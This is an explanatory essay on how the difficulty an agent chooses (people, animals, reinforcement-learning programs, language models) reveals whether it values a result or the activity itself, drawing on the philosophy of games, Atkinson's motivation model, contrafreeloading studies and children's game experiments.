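# Telling outcome-seeking from process-seeking agents by the difficulty they choose

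## What is the difference between wanting a result and wanting to do the activity?

People, animals and some computer programs can often choose how hard to make a task, and their choice is a clue to what they value. An agent (anything that acts towards goals) has a reason to make the task easier if it wants only the result, but a reason to keep it hard, or at least not trivial, if it values doing the task. The idea draws on the philosophy of games, experimental psychology and the part of computer science that trains programs by reward.

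Suppose a pilot offers two people at the foot of a mountain a free helicopter flight to the summit. One is a technician who accepts because she only wants to get to the top to repair a weather station. The other is a mountaineer, who declines. The philosopher Thomas Hurka uses the example of a mountaineer refusing a helicopter in the first part of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, and explains that climbers accept this restriction because they want to climb. The technician is an outcome-seeking agent, one that values a result and treats the activity only as a way to get it. The mountaineer is a process-seeking agent, one that values the activity itself, whether or not it achieves the result. The flight is a completion offer, an offer to give an agent the result without the agent doing the task.

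Refusing the helicopter doesn't prove that a mountaineer is process-seeking. A second mountaineer might take no pleasure in climbing and refuse only to be able to say truthfully "I climbed it". This mountaineer is still outcome-seeking, because the climb is part of the desired result. Offering a flight can't distinguish the two, but offering a choice of routes might. If every route counts equally as having climbed the mountain, the one who wants the boast should take the gentlest, while the one who loves climbing may well pick something steeper.

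### Unnecessary obstacles

Games are the clearest case of people choosing the harder way on purpose, and much of the philosophy of games starts from Bernard Suits's definition in *The Elements of Sport* (1973): "Playing a game is the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." Suits offered this as a rough summary of a longer definition, in which a player aims at a state of affairs that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. The player uses only permitted means, under rules that prohibit more efficient ones, and accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible. Suits called the state of affairs the pre-lusory goal (from the Latin *ludus*, game) and winning by permitted means the lusory goal. A runner who cuts across the infield and crosses the line first has reached the pre-lusory goal but has not won. Someone who takes a helicopter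 to a summit has likewise reached only the pre-lusory goal of standing there.

A short dialogue in the same essay comes close to a test of motive. Smith wants to get from A to C to hear a concert, but a rule forbids taking the quickest route, through B. Smith draws up a petition against the rule and asks Jones, who is also going to C, to sign. Jones refuses, having no particular interest in being at C but wanting to get there before Robinson without going through B. The authorities had mistaken Smith for a competitor in a race. Smith and Jones face the same roundabout journey, and someone watching them on the road would see no difference. Their motives become distinguishable when the petition gives each of them a chance to make the journey easier.

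Using a difficult method is not, by itself, good evidence that an agent wants to do the activity. Hurka gives the example of a farmer who is not playing a game when he harvests by hand, because he would much rather use a machine but cannot afford one. A difficult choice is evidence of motive only if an easier option was available and the agent knew it.

A process-seeking agent doesn't want unlimited obstacles, either. Suits remarks that players of a new and difficult game often agree to ease the rules. If they make the rules too easy, it stops working as a game, and if they make them too strict, nobody can play. For example, nobody could finish a race if the finish line were away from the track and runners weren't allowed to leave the track. A player who changes an impossible game into a hard one may love it as much as before, but it would be odd for that player to keep easing the rules until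 success was certain.

### Activities with and without an end-point

The distinction is much older than the theory of games. Aristotle observes in *Nicomachean Ethics* that some ends are activities and others are products apart from the activities that produce them, as health is the product of medicine and a ship is the product of shipbuilding. In *Metaphysics*, he adds a way to tell the two apart. Seeing is complete at every instant, so someone who is seeing has already seen, whereas someone who is building a house has not yet built it. Hurka's modern counterpart to building a house is driving to Toronto, since you are no longer driving there once you have driven there.

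A process-seeking agent can also choose an activity that aims at an end beyond itself. A climb, like house-building, is over when its goal is reached, but the mountaineer values it for its own sake, as Aristotle's philosopher values thinking. Hurka concludes that games combine the two kinds of activity, because they are structured around an external end but their value lies in the pursuit. Aristotle would have resisted this, since he held that where an end lies apart from the action, the product is by nature better than the activity. Whoever is right about value, it is fairly safe to say that a process-seeking agent usually needs a goal, because without a summit there is nothing to climb. The presence of a goal therefore does not reveal which kind of agent is pursuing it.

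### Trying to win without playing for the win

Effort does not reveal whether an agent wants the result or the activity, either. C. Thi Nguyen's *Games* (2020) distinguishes the goal a player aims at during play from the player's purpose in playing. In achievement play the two match, because the player wants the win, either for itself or for something that follows from it, such as prize money. In striving play the player temporarily adopts the wish to win in order to experience the struggle. If the result in question is winning, achievement players are outcome-seeking and striving players are process-seeking.

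A striving player still has to try to win. Nguyen's clearest examples are what he calls stupid games, where failing is the fun part, but only if the players are trying to succeed. The best moment in Twister is when everybody falls over, which is funny only because they were trying to stay up. Striving players have to try to win at chess and tennis too. In *Games and the Art of Agency*, Nguyen (2019) asks what would happen if striving players kept their real purpose in mind throughout. They would have good reason to put off winning any game without a time limit, so that they could keep playing. Nguyen tells of a friend's ten-year-old son who did roughly this at Monopoly. The boy was enjoying beating his father so much that he kept slipping him money to prolong the game. Nguyen thinks the story is funny because the boy has misunderstood how games work. A player who wants to be absorbed in a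 game must treat winning almost as a final end while playing.

If that is right, then concentration, effort and disappointment at losing will look much the same in both sorts of player. The difference should appear earlier, when the player decides what to play, against whom and on what terms. Nguyen gives the example of playing racquetball with his spouse. They are evenly matched, and he plays all-out to win. Suppose a professional offers free lessons to him alone. An achievement player should take them, but Nguyen would refuse because he would pull ahead and the matches would become less exciting.

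The lessons would make winning easier, and the husband refuses them off court, when the temporary wish to win doesn't influence him. The case is limited as evidence because it is a thought experiment, and because a husband might also refuse lessons out of kindness to a partner who would otherwise lose every week. But it does show that we can look for evidence in the choices players make about difficulty when they aren't playing.

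Nguyen also warns against equating striving play with doing something for its intrinsic value. Someone who runs marathons for their health is process-seeking about the finish line, because a taxi there would be no use to them. The same runner might gladly swap the running for a pill that did the same good, which would make them outcome-seeking about health. An agent is therefore outcome-seeking or process-seeking only in relation to a particular result.

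Philosophers also disagree about what players gain from obstacles. Hurka holds that difficult activities are good in themselves, and that choosing them for their difficulty is a further good. In *Defending Games*, a reply to Hurka and other critics, Nguyen treats this as a major opposing view and considers aesthetic value at least as important as achievement. An easy game might therefore be worth playing for the sense of power and ease it gives. This dispute affects any test that uses difficulty, because Hurka's view implies that people who value the activity should tend to choose the harder versions they can manage. If Nguyen is right, some of them will sensibly choose an easy setting, and an observer would mistake them for people who only want to win.

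### What counts as difficult

The difficulty of a task setting for a particular agent is the probability that the agent fails at it, or 1 − *p* if the agent succeeds with probability *p*. Suppose a child throwing rings at a peg lands nine in ten from one metre and three in ten from three metres. The difficulties for that child are 0.1 and 0.7. Both settings are easy for an adult who almost never misses from either distance. Hurka makes the same point about tying shoelaces, which is no achievement unless the person has a disability that makes it one.

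Hurka's own notion of difficulty is wider and takes in complexity, physical challenge and the skill a task requires. These often go along with a high chance of failure, and it is worth keeping them apart from it:

- **Effort.** Carrying forty boxes upstairs is exhausting, and a healthy adult will almost certainly manage it. Guessing a stranger's four-digit code in one try takes no effort and fails 9,999 times in 10,000.
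- **Length.** Copying out a long list takes all afternoon without being hard, although a long task does give more chances for a slip.
- **Complexity.** A task with many interlocking steps has more places to go wrong, as Hurka notes, but a practised pianist can play a very intricate piece with hardly any risk of breaking down.

An agent that avoids the forty boxes may dislike effort, so its choice does not show how it feels about the risk of failure. If an experimenter changes effort and difficulty together, they cannot tell which one the agent was responding to.

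This definition counts some unchallenging games as difficult. Hurka calls rock, paper, scissors unchallenging, and most people would agree. Yet against an opponent who throws at random, a player wins only one round in three on average, so by rate of failure the game is harder than the child's throw from one metre. No skill would prevent these failures, because they come from luck. Suits thought that games of pure chance offer players hope and fear instead of the exercise of skill. The source of the difficulty therefore matters as well as its size, since someone who enjoys using a skill may want a real risk of failure and still have no interest in a coin toss.

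### Rewards and artificial agents

An observer has to infer a person's motive, but the builder of some artificial agents knows what they were rewarded for, because the builder specified it. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program to act in ways that bring more total reward. The program's policy is its rule for choosing which action to take in each situation, or with what probability to take each one.

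A builder who wants a robot to reach a door might give it one point for arriving and nothing otherwise. This is an extrinsic reward, meaning that it comes from the environment or another party. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own activity or learning, such as a point whenever the robot gets better at predicting the effects of its own movements. Intrinsic reward is related to what philosophers call intrinsic value but is not the same, since a robot that earns points for better predictions is still rewarded for something its activity produces rather than for the activity itself. A reward is also only a tool for shaping a policy, and the finished policy may aim at something other than what the builder rewarded.

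It is harder to tell whether an agent cares about results or activities when the agent is a language model. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write and hold a conversation. Developers then usually train it further, in part by reinforcement learning, to give responses that people or automatic checks score highly. No one specifies during this process whether the model should care about results or activities. Asking the model doesn't help much, because people often write that they love a challenge, and a model that has learned from their writing can produce the same sentence whatever its policy aims at. Its choices between easy and hard tasks are at least a different kind of evidence.

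### Mixed motives, and the wish to improve

Few real agents want only the result or only the activity. Aristotle noted that people choose honour, pleasure and reason for their own sake, and would do so even if nothing came of them, but also choose them for the sake of happiness. Nguyen allows that the same person may play poker for both the money and the joy of the struggle. Hurka gives the example of the baseball player Pete Rose, whom many disliked for how much he would do to win. Late in a 1975 World Series game, Rose told the other team's coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. Rose's team lost, and afterwards he said much the same to his own manager.

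An agent can give some weight to the result and some to the activity, and these weights can change. *What's Lost When We Trade Play For Metrics And Optimization* describes how rock climbing brought Nguyen joy until he began chasing scores. Climbers grade climbs by difficulty, and according to Prospect's magazine profile *C Thi Nguyen*, he kept wanting to complete one particular climb. A climber who is chasing scores may choose a hard route for its grade, which is a result.

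Wanting to learn or improve is a third motive, and it fits neither category neatly. A climber who picks a hard route to become a better climber wants a product, skill, and in that respect resembles the technician. But the climber can't gain that skill by taking a helicopter, and a route mastered long ago won't teach much, so in practice this climber behaves much like the mountaineer. The product can also be self-knowledge. In *Fun Isn't Easy*, Goddu, Rule and colleagues discuss the idea that play serves "competence-based curiosity", a wish to find out what one is able to do. That wish gives someone a reason to make a game harder even if they don't value the game for its own sake.

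An agent's choice of difficulty can be evidence of its motive when it sets the difficulty of its own task, knows that easier settings exist, and is offered a flat prize, meaning a reward for success that is the same at every difficulty. If it wants only the result, it should choose the setting at which it is most likely to succeed. If it also values the activity, and the activity is better when challenging, it should be willing to accept a lower chance of success. The more it values the activity, the more of that chance it should be willing to give up, short of making the task hopeless. Keeping the task hard is therefore some evidence that the agent values doing it, unless a wish to learn, a misjudgement of its own ability or some other cause explains the choice just as well.

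## What difficulty should each kind of agent choose?

Suppose a child playing ring-toss can stand as close to the peg as she likes and gets a sticker if her ring lands on it. Where she should stand depends on how much she wants the sticker, how much she minds the effort and how much she enjoys throwing. A simple model can combine these into one sum. Its numbers are invented, so it is useful only for seeing which choices follow from which motives.

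Write *d* for difficulty, from 0 to 1, so that her chance of success is 1 − *d*. Three things then matter to her:

- The sticker is worth *V* to her if she wins. It is a flat prize, so on average it brings her *V*(1 − *d*).
- Harder throws take more out of her, at an effort cost of *kd*.
- The activity itself is worth 4*Ad*(1 − *d*). This is zero at both ends, where she already knows what will happen, and highest at *d* = 0.5, where it equals *A*. The 4 is there only to make the peak equal *A*.

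Her total is therefore

*U*(*d*) = *V*(1 − *d*) − *kd* + 4*Ad*(1 − *d*).

To find the best spot, imagine her starting right over the peg and edging backwards. Every unit of difficulty costs her *V* + *k*, in lost chances at the sticker and in extra effort. In return the activity gets better at a rate of 4*A*(1 − 2*d*), which is large near the peg and shrinks to nothing at the halfway point. She should keep edging back until the gain no longer covers the cost, which happens when 4*A*(1 − 2*d*) = *V* + *k*. Solving for *d* gives her best difficulty:

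*d*\* = 1/2 − (*V* + *k*)/(8*A*).

If this comes out below 0, she should stay at 0. With *A* = 1 and no effort cost, the results are:

| Worth of the sticker (*V*) | Best difficulty (*d*\*) | Chance of winning | Total value of playing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A pure outcome-seeker gets nothing from the activity, so *A* = 0 and only *V*(1 − *d*) − *kd* remains. That falls steadily as *d* rises, so the outcome-seeker should stand over the peg no matter how little it values the sticker.

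The child in the bottom row of the table enjoys throwing exactly as much as the child in the top row, but she still stands over the peg because she wants the sticker four times as much as she wants the best possible game. So choosing the easiest setting doesn't prove that an agent is indifferent to the activity. Effort also makes the choice harder to interpret, because *V* and *k* enter the formula in the same way. A child who tires easily (*k* = 1) and has no sticker to win should stand at 0.375, the same place as a tireless child playing for a sticker worth 1.

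### How realistic is the model?

The prize term has some support, even for young children. Bayless and Schlottmann (2010), in *Skill-Related Uncertainty and Expected Value in 5- to 7-Year-Olds*, asked 32 London schoolchildren how happy a puppet would be to play various marble-rolling games for small, medium or large bags of sweets. If children multiply the chance of winning by the size of the prize, a bigger bag should raise their ratings more for an easy game than for a hard one. On average it did, in both age groups, but only 18 of the 32 children showed the pattern individually, and it was statistically significant in only four.

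Treating the chance of success as fixed at each setting is a simplification. In *A robust measure of complexity* (Bronnikov and Tsakas, 2025), an agent decides how much attention to give a problem before answering, so a larger reward can lead it to give more attention and so improve its chance of being right. The same could happen at ring-toss. Suppose a child hits three throws in ten from three metres when she is messing about, and four in ten when there is a sticker to win. If she stays on the three-metre line, an observer who records where she stands will see no change, although the difficulty has dropped from 0.7 to 0.6.

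The activity curve is the least certain part. The idea that people most enjoy a challenge that roughly matches their skill is popular in psychology and game design, but the evidence is mixed. In *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment* (Cutting, Deterding and colleagues, 2023), 311 people played a tactical board game against a computer opponent that steered towards losing by 15 points, drawing, or winning by 15, depending on the group. The steering worked and the players didn't notice it, but it made no significant difference to their enjoyment or engagement.

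That result fits the curve poorly, although Cutting and colleagues allow that the best balance might not be a draw. Their players also didn't choose the difficulty. They review earlier research on a large online maths game, which people played for longer the easier it was. A follow-up found the same, except that when players knowingly chose their own difficulty, they played longest at intermediate levels. Brändle, Wu and Schulz (2025), in *Leveling up fun*, likewise found that people preferred intermediate levels in every video game studied, but also that they liked levels about as hard as they had expected and were motivated by achievement.

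So it is reasonable to guess that people who set their own difficulty enjoy intermediate difficulty most, but this is still an assumption. If throwing were equally pleasant from every distance, process-seekers and outcome-seekers would both stand over the peg when offered the same prize for success from any distance. Enjoyment may vary with difficulty in other ways for other agents. For a program rewarded for learning progress (the rate at which it is improving), the most rewarding difficulty would change as the program learned.

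### Prizes that grow with difficulty

With a scaled prize, the sticker's worth depends on where the child stands, so a win at difficulty *d* brings *V* times *d*. Competitive diving works this way, since a diver's score is the judges' marks multiplied by the dive's degree of difficulty. The child wins with probability 1 − *d*, so the scaled sticker is worth *Vd*(1 − *d*) on average.

That expression has the same shape as the activity curve, so a pure outcome-seeker with no effort cost should now stand at 0.5, where a process-seeker stands when there is no prize. Adding some love of throwing doesn't change this, because the total becomes (*V* + 4*A*)*d*(1 − *d*), which peaks at 0.5 whatever *V* and *A* are. An observer therefore couldn't tell from where people stand which of them enjoy the game.

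The outcome-seeker's best choice also depends on how the prize grows with difficulty. If the prize grows with the square of difficulty, the average prize is *Vd*²(1 − *d*), and the best choice rises to a difficulty of two thirds, which is harder than a process-seeker would choose for fun. Inferring motives from difficulty therefore requires knowing the reward for success at each setting, including unannounced rewards such as admiration.

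Success may also be more rewarding when the task is harder. Atkinson (1957), in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior*, built an influential psychological model on that idea. A person's motivation to do a task is the product of the strength of their motive, their own estimate of the chance of success, and the incentive, meaning how attractive success would be. Atkinson assumed that the incentive equals one minus the probability of success. A task with a 90 per cent chance of success offers an incentive of only 0.1, because there is little pride in doing something easy, while a task with a 10 per cent chance offers 0.9. If *M* is the strength of the motive and *P* is the chance of success, motivation is *M* × *P* × (1 − *P*). When *M* = 1, motivation rises from 0.09 at *P* = 0.1 to a peak of 0.25 at *P* = 0.5, then falls back to 0.09 at *P* = 0.9. People who mainly want to achieve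 should therefore choose tasks they have an even chance of completing.

Since *P* is 1 − *d*, Atkinson's formula is the activity curve with *M* in place of 4*A*. Atkinson's achievers, though, are motivated by the pride that comes with success, and they get none if they fail. In Nguyen's terms they are achievement players, and so outcome-seeking about the win, but they choose the same difficulty as somebody who loves the throwing.

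### People who fear failure

Atkinson also modeled people who mainly want to avoid failing. Failing at an easy task is humiliating and failing at a very hard one is barely embarrassing, so he set the shame of failure equal to the chance of success. The expected shame is low for easy tasks because failure is unlikely, and low for very hard tasks because failure brings little shame. It is greatest at middle difficulty. People who fear failure would rather not play at all, but if they must, they should choose either the easiest task or the hardest one.

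The prediction matters for any test of motive because it implies that people who take no pleasure in a game can still have a reason to choose its hardest setting. They may also switch from the easiest task to the hardest. If they fail at the easiest task, it no longer feels safe, and since nothing easier is available, the hardest task becomes the least threatening one left. Atkinson pointed out that an observer might mistake this switch for an attempt to impress people.

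As early evidence, Atkinson cited a ring-toss experiment that the psychologist David McClelland ran with five-year-olds. Children with a strong achievement motive took more of their throws from a modest distance. Children with a weak motive more often stood right next to the peg, or so far away that they had almost no chance of success.

Later results gave the model less support. Slade and Rush (1991), in *Achievement Motivation and the Dynamics of Task Difficulty Choices*, tested it with 126 students who watched simulated aircraft instruments and had to react quickly when a reading went wrong. They adjusted five difficulty levels to each student's reaction times, so that everyone had an even chance of success at level 3. On average, students who were more eager to succeed than afraid to fail began at level 2.727, and those who were more afraid began at 2.733. The two groups also spread their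 first choices over the five levels in much the same way, so the similar averages don't hide a split with the fearful students at levels 1 and 5 and the eager ones in the middle. Both groups then moved to harder levels, the eager students somewhat faster.

People who are eager to succeed seem to choose harder tasks than predicted, with less than an even chance of success. Petrovsky (2022), in *Risk-Taking as Designed by Lefebvre*, summarises the research as showing that they prefer a 0.3 to 0.4 chance of success, which is a difficulty of 0.6 to 0.7, and that the results for people who avoid failure are ambiguous. Atkinson had noticed a peak near one in three and suggested that a strong wish to succeed makes people overestimate their chances. A child with a one in three chance may feel that she has an even chance. If that is right, people choose by the difficulty they perceive, and someone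 who looks bold to an observer may just be overestimating their chances.

### Watching the choice change

A child who stands at a middling distance might love throwing, want to feel proud, be practising, be aiming for a scaled prize or have misjudged her aim, so we can learn little from the difficulty she chooses alone. The difficulty shift, which is the change in her choice when somebody adds a flat prize, is more informative.

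In the model, adding a prize worth *V* lowers the best difficulty by *V*/(8*A*), as long as the result isn't below 0. This reduction doesn't depend on the effort cost. For a sticker worth 1, a child with no effort cost moves from 0.5 to 0.375, and a child with an effort cost of 1 moves from 0.375 to 0.25. Both move by 0.125 because the sticker is worth the same to each of them, and so is the throwing. The move also shows that the child knew which throws were easier and could have chosen them earlier, which makes it less likely that she had been standing far back by mistake.

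Using several sizes of prize is better still. As the prize grows, someone who enjoys the activity should choose gradually easier tasks, whereas someone who stands at the far line out of fear should move straight to the peg for even a tiny prize. In Atkinson's formula for fear of failure, the easiest and hardest tasks are tied because failure is expected to hurt equally little at both. A prize of the same value at every distance breaks the tie, because only the easiest task is likely to win it.

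A large shift may mean that the child cares little for throwing or that she badly wants stickers, and an observer seldom knows which. We should expect no shift from an outcome-seeker who dislikes effort and was already at 0, from a child who doesn't want the sticker, or from one who loves the game so much that the sticker hardly matters. Knowing where the child started narrows down the explanations. Pride is harder to rule out, since people who want to feel proud should also give up difficulty gradually.

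Bayless and Schlottmann's marble study gives a small example. Before playing, the children picked which of three games to try first, and 21 of the 32 took the easiest. At the end they picked one game to play for a sticker they could keep, and 26 took the easiest. None of the other six chose the hardest. The shift was statistically significant (*z* = −2.06; the paper prints the *p* value as .40, but that *z* corresponds to about .04).

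This is what we would expect if some of the children were trading off winning against playing an interesting game. The children succeeded about 76, 48 and 29 per cent of the time at the three games. At those rates, in the model with *A* = 1 and no effort cost, a child who enjoys the activity should prefer the middle game if the sticker is worth less than about 0.96 to her, and the easiest game if it is worth more. But the sticker always came last, after every child had rolled the marble 27 times, so experience might have produced the same shift. Choosing what to try first is also not quite the same as choosing what to play for fun, since the children knew they would get to the other games anyway.

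### What choosing at random looks like

An agent that has no prize to win, loses nothing by making an effort and has no interest in the activity has *V*, *k* and *A* all equal to 0. Every difficulty is worth the same to it, so it may as well choose at random. A similar case arises in Atkinson's model when the wish to succeed and the fear of failing are equally strong. They cancel at every difficulty, so the choice depends on something outside the model, such as a desire for approval.

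An indifferent agent that chooses uniformly at random between 0 and 1 will average 0.5, the same as a process-seeker. But about a fifth of its choices will be below 0.2 and another fifth above 0.8, whereas a process-seeker should keep choosing values near the middle. Neither a single choice from each agent nor an average over a group will show this difference.

Adding a prize doesn't solve the problem either. If an indifferent agent starts to care about the prize, the average difficulty it chooses will drop from 0.5 to 0. This looks like a large loss of interest in challenge, even though the agent never had any.

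The number of settings and the starting setting also affect what we should expect by chance. With three settings, an agent choosing at random will avoid the easiest two times in three. Only 11 of the 32 marble-rolling children chose one of the harder two, so they leaned clearly towards easy games even before there was a sticker. If a game starts on its easiest setting, every change makes it harder, so a child who just likes fiddling with things will seem to like challenge.

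Win-irrelevant settings, which don't affect the chance of success, can be used to measure how much children fiddle with settings for its own sake. Suppose 40 children in 100 move the throwing line back and 38 swap the red rings for blue ones. Most of those who moved the line probably just liked changing things. If only 5 change the colour instead of 38, the children were responding to something about distance. The comparison is fair only if the two settings are equally easy to notice and change and have the same number of options. It also doesn't show why the children preferred the longer distance, since throwing from further back looks more impressive as well as being harder.

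### Offering the result for nothing

The sharpest test is the completion offer, in which each child in the table gets her sticker if she agrees not to throw. The child who values the sticker at 1 should refuse, because she would be giving up a game worth 1.56 in total. The child who values it at 2 should also refuse, though she would lose less by accepting, since her game is worth 2.25. The child who values it at 4 should be indifferent. A pure outcome-seeker is also indifferent, but only because the model makes the easiest throw certain and effortless. In practice even a sure throw takes a moment, so the outcome-seeker should accept.

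Offering the prize without the game still distinguishes the two agents when the prize scales with difficulty, although their choice of difficulty no longer does. If a win pays 2*d*, the outcome-seeker and the process-seeker both choose a difficulty of 0.5, where a win pays 1. If each is then offered that 1 without having to play, the outcome-seeker should accept, because it would win only half the time by playing. The process-seeker, with *A* = 1, should refuse, because playing gives it an average of 0.5 from the prize and another 1 from the game itself.

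The offer doesn't rely on the doubtful activity curve, either. If people enjoy a game equally at every difficulty, as Cutting and colleagues' results might suggest, process-seekers and outcome-seekers will both choose the easiest setting for a flat prize. Only the process-seekers, though, will mind being told they needn't play. Someone who chose the hardest setting out of fear should be glad to accept the offer.

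This test can't rule out pride either, as with the climber who wanted to be able to boast. An experimenter might try to remove the pride by hiding the result of each throw, but that could also remove a good part of the fun, which may come from watching the ring land.

Biologists have made animals a version of this offer for decades, letting them choose between free food and food they must work for. They call it contrafreeloading when an animal works for food it could have had for free. Food is a convenient prize because an animal presumably takes no pride in earning it.

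The condition that the agent can't have both is easy to overlook. In *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*, Delgado, Han and Bain (2021) gave 17 pet cats a tray of food and a puzzle holding the same amount, side by side for half an hour. No cat ate more from the puzzle than from the tray, and eight ate less than a tenth of the food in the puzzle. Four cats ate enough from the puzzle to count as willing to work, but they also ate most of the food they were offered. A hungry cat that empties the tray and then starts on the puzzle hasn't chosen one over the other.

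In *Contrafreeloading in kea (Nestor notabilis) in comparison to Grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)*, Smith, Bastos and colleagues (2022) let eight kea, playful parrots from New Zealand, choose either an open cup or one with a lid they had to pop off, but not both. The kea chose the lidded cup about 90 per cent of the time when it held the better food, as any outcome-seeker might, and 8 per cent of the time when it held the worse food. When both cups held identical food, which is the true completion offer, they chose the lidded cup 44 per cent of the time.

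That last number is close to chance, but the kea weren't choosing at random in general, since they chose so consistently when the foods differed. They seem to have cared a good deal about the food and very little about the lid. When both cups were empty, they chose the lidded one two thirds of the time, which suggests they may have somewhat liked removing lids. Smith and colleagues doubt that the birds found this rewarding in itself, because only two of the eight showed a clear preference. Even a firm preference for the lid could have come from boredom, habit or a wish to learn where to find food.

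Delgado and colleagues note that animals contrafreeload less when they are hungry and when the work is harder, and the model fits this finding too. In the model, an agent that accepts a completion offer loses (4*A* − *V* − *k*)²/(16*A*), as long as its best difficulty is above 0. Hunger raises *V* and harder work raises *k*, and either change makes the loss smaller. An animal that takes free food when it is starving may therefore turn it down when it is well fed.

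The answer can also depend on the activity. Smith and colleagues offered the same kea a choice between walnuts in the shell and walnuts already shelled, and all eight preferred the shelled ones. In an earlier experiment, two of five Grey parrots given that choice preferred to crack the nuts themselves.

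## Do children make a game harder when they play for fun?

On average, children do make a game harder when they play for fun, although in the most direct study they designed a game and didn't have to play it as they had set it up. Junyi Chu, Joshua Rule, Mariel Goddu and colleagues published the study in *Developmental Psychology* in December 2025, after earlier versions circulated as *Fun Isn't Easy*. They had children set up a new game either for fun or to win, and compared how hard the children made it.

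### Designing a bowling game

Children aged 5 to 10 played a game called Beach Bowling, choosing one of three levels for each of eight settings. Four settings were win-relevant, meaning they changed the chance of success, and the other four were win-irrelevant. Children playing to win earned stickers on an all-or-nothing basis, so a near miss earned nothing. A child who wanted only the stickers would do best to choose the easiest level of all four win-relevant settings.

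Chu, Rule and colleagues counted easy as 1, medium as 2 and hard as 3, and averaged over the four settings. If a child chooses easy *E* times, medium *M* times and hard *H* times, the score is

(*E* + 2*M* + 3*H*)/4.

Easy counts as 1, medium as 2 and hard as 3, so two easy choices, one medium and one hard give an average score of (1 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.75. Scores can range from 1 to 3. They reflect only the order of the settings and don't measure the chance of failing.

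| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 80 | 44 |
| Games each child set up | Both | One |
| Practice beforehand | None | Tried the medium level |
| Average score for fun | 2.06 | 2.17 |
| Average score to win | 1.67 | 1.66 |

In Experiment 1, 54 of the 80 children (67.5 per cent) chose harder win-relevant settings when playing for fun than when playing to win. The other 26 made the two games equally hard or made the one they played to win harder. So about one in three children didn't show the expected difference, even though the same child made both choices.

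In the preprint, Goddu and colleagues report that children generally preferred similar settings for fun and for winning when those settings didn't affect their chance of winning, so they weren't simply changing things for the sake of it. In a pilot presented at a 2022 conference, Goddu and colleagues asked 37 children aged 4 to 10 about a bowling game and calculated how far each child's choices for fun differed from the same child's choices for winning. The difference averaged 0.33 for settings that affected the chance of winning and 0.03 for settings that didn't.

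Chu, Rule and colleagues also asked the children whether each setting mattered. The children judged the win-relevant settings more important for winning than the win-irrelevant ones, so they understood the game. But they judged both kinds irrelevant to having fun, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they made the game harder because a harder game is more fun. Perhaps children can't easily say what makes a game enjoyable. Or perhaps their answers were accurate, and they chose harder settings when playing for fun only because they no longer had a reason to choose easy ones.

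Chu, Rule and colleagues asked the children which of the two games they preferred, and the children split evenly. If the harder game were simply more enjoyable, most of them should have picked it, but the thought of stickers may have made up the difference for some, so their preferences don't settle the question.

### Wanting a challenge, or no longer caring about ease

A child with no preference who chose levels at random would score 2 on average, and the average for fun in Experiment 1 was 2.06. If 80 children each picked four levels at random, their overall average would fall between about 1.91 and 2.09 in 95% of experiments, so random choice could easily produce 2.06. The drop to 1.67 shows that children wanted an easier game when they were trying to win, but not that they wanted a challenge when they were playing for fun.

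Experiment 2 better distinguishes a preference about difficulty from indifference to it, because the children had already tried the medium level. Children who didn't care about difficulty could leave the game as it was or pick levels at random, and neither would move the average away from medium. But on average, the children playing for fun chose harder levels and those playing to win chose easier ones.

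It is less clear how much harder the children made the game when playing for fun. Chu, Rule and colleagues give the average shift from medium as +0.3 for fun and −0.47 for winning. But medium is 2, and the average scores were 2.17 for fun, which is only 0.17 above it, and 1.66 for winning, which is 0.34 below it, so the shifts must come from a different calculation. The choice of figure affects how easily chance could explain the rise. If 22 of the 44 children were playing for fun, random choices would give that group an average between about 1.83 and 2.17 95% of the time. The observed score is at the edge of that range, but a rise of 0.3 on the same scale would be well outside it.

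Some children probably wanted more challenge than the medium level offered, though the average preference was probably mild. The subtitle of *Fun Isn't Easy* now has similarly cautious wording. In a 2023 version, children "choose more difficult options" when playing for fun, while in the later preprint they "selectively manipulate task difficulty", which also covers children who make the game easier when playing to win.

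The practice round may also have encouraged the children to try a harder level. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Children seek further challenges when they succeed on difficult tasks* (2026), researchers at Brown University found that children aged 5 to 7 considered their earlier success on difficult tasks when deciding whether to attempt more. Success on easy tasks encouraged them much less. A child who bowled well on medium might therefore have moved up out of confidence. This could explain why the children playing for fun moved up instead of staying on medium, but it can't explain the gap between the two groups, since both had the same practice and the children playing to win moved down.

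The experimenters labelled the options easy, medium and hard, so children are unlikely to have chosen a hard setting by mistake. But they could have responded to the word without thinking about the game, perhaps because they had learned that adults admire people who choose hard things. In Experiment 1 the children also heard both instructions, so some may have guessed that the adult expected two different answers. Experiment 2 avoids that problem because each child heard only one instruction, and the difference between choices made for fun and choices made to win was no smaller.

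The scores for winning are also puzzling. A pure outcome-seeker should score 1, but the children averaged about 1.67. If carelessness alone explained this, children who otherwise always chose easy would have to pick at random two-thirds of the time, which seems like a lot for children who knew which settings mattered. Perhaps they still wanted a decent game, or wanted to feel proud of winning it. In the ring-toss model, a moderate prize makes the best setting easier without making it the easiest. But these choices were hypothetical, and with no sticker actually at stake, a child lost nothing by asking for a harder game.

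### When children had to do the extra work

Younger children have made similar choices in a real task. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, sent 38 four- and five-year-olds to fetch things from two rooms at a children's museum. One room had a cup of pencils on a low desk and more pencils stuck to the wall, some too high to reach without jumping. The other had a box of stickers at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet. For one room, the experimenter said she needed a pencil or some stickers and asked the child to help. For the other, she suggested that the child play a game of trying to get one.

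When they were helping, 7 of the 38 children (18 per cent) made an unnecessary effort, such as jumping for a pencil or following the spiral. When they were playing, 25 (66 per cent) did. One child walked round the spiral five times and another walked it backwards. The contrast didn't depend on hearing both instructions, because it also appeared on the first trial, when 14 of 19 children made an unnecessary effort while playing and 2 of 19 did while helping.

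Of the 12 children who didn't run straight to the box, 11 kept to the spiral, and all 13 who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it. This is hard to explain if playing children merely stop caring about efficiency, since a child with no interest in getting to the stickers quickly might wander about the carpet. Much like Suits's game players, the children gave themselves an unnecessary constraint and then acted efficiently within it, which Chu and Schulz call "conditionally rational" behaviour.

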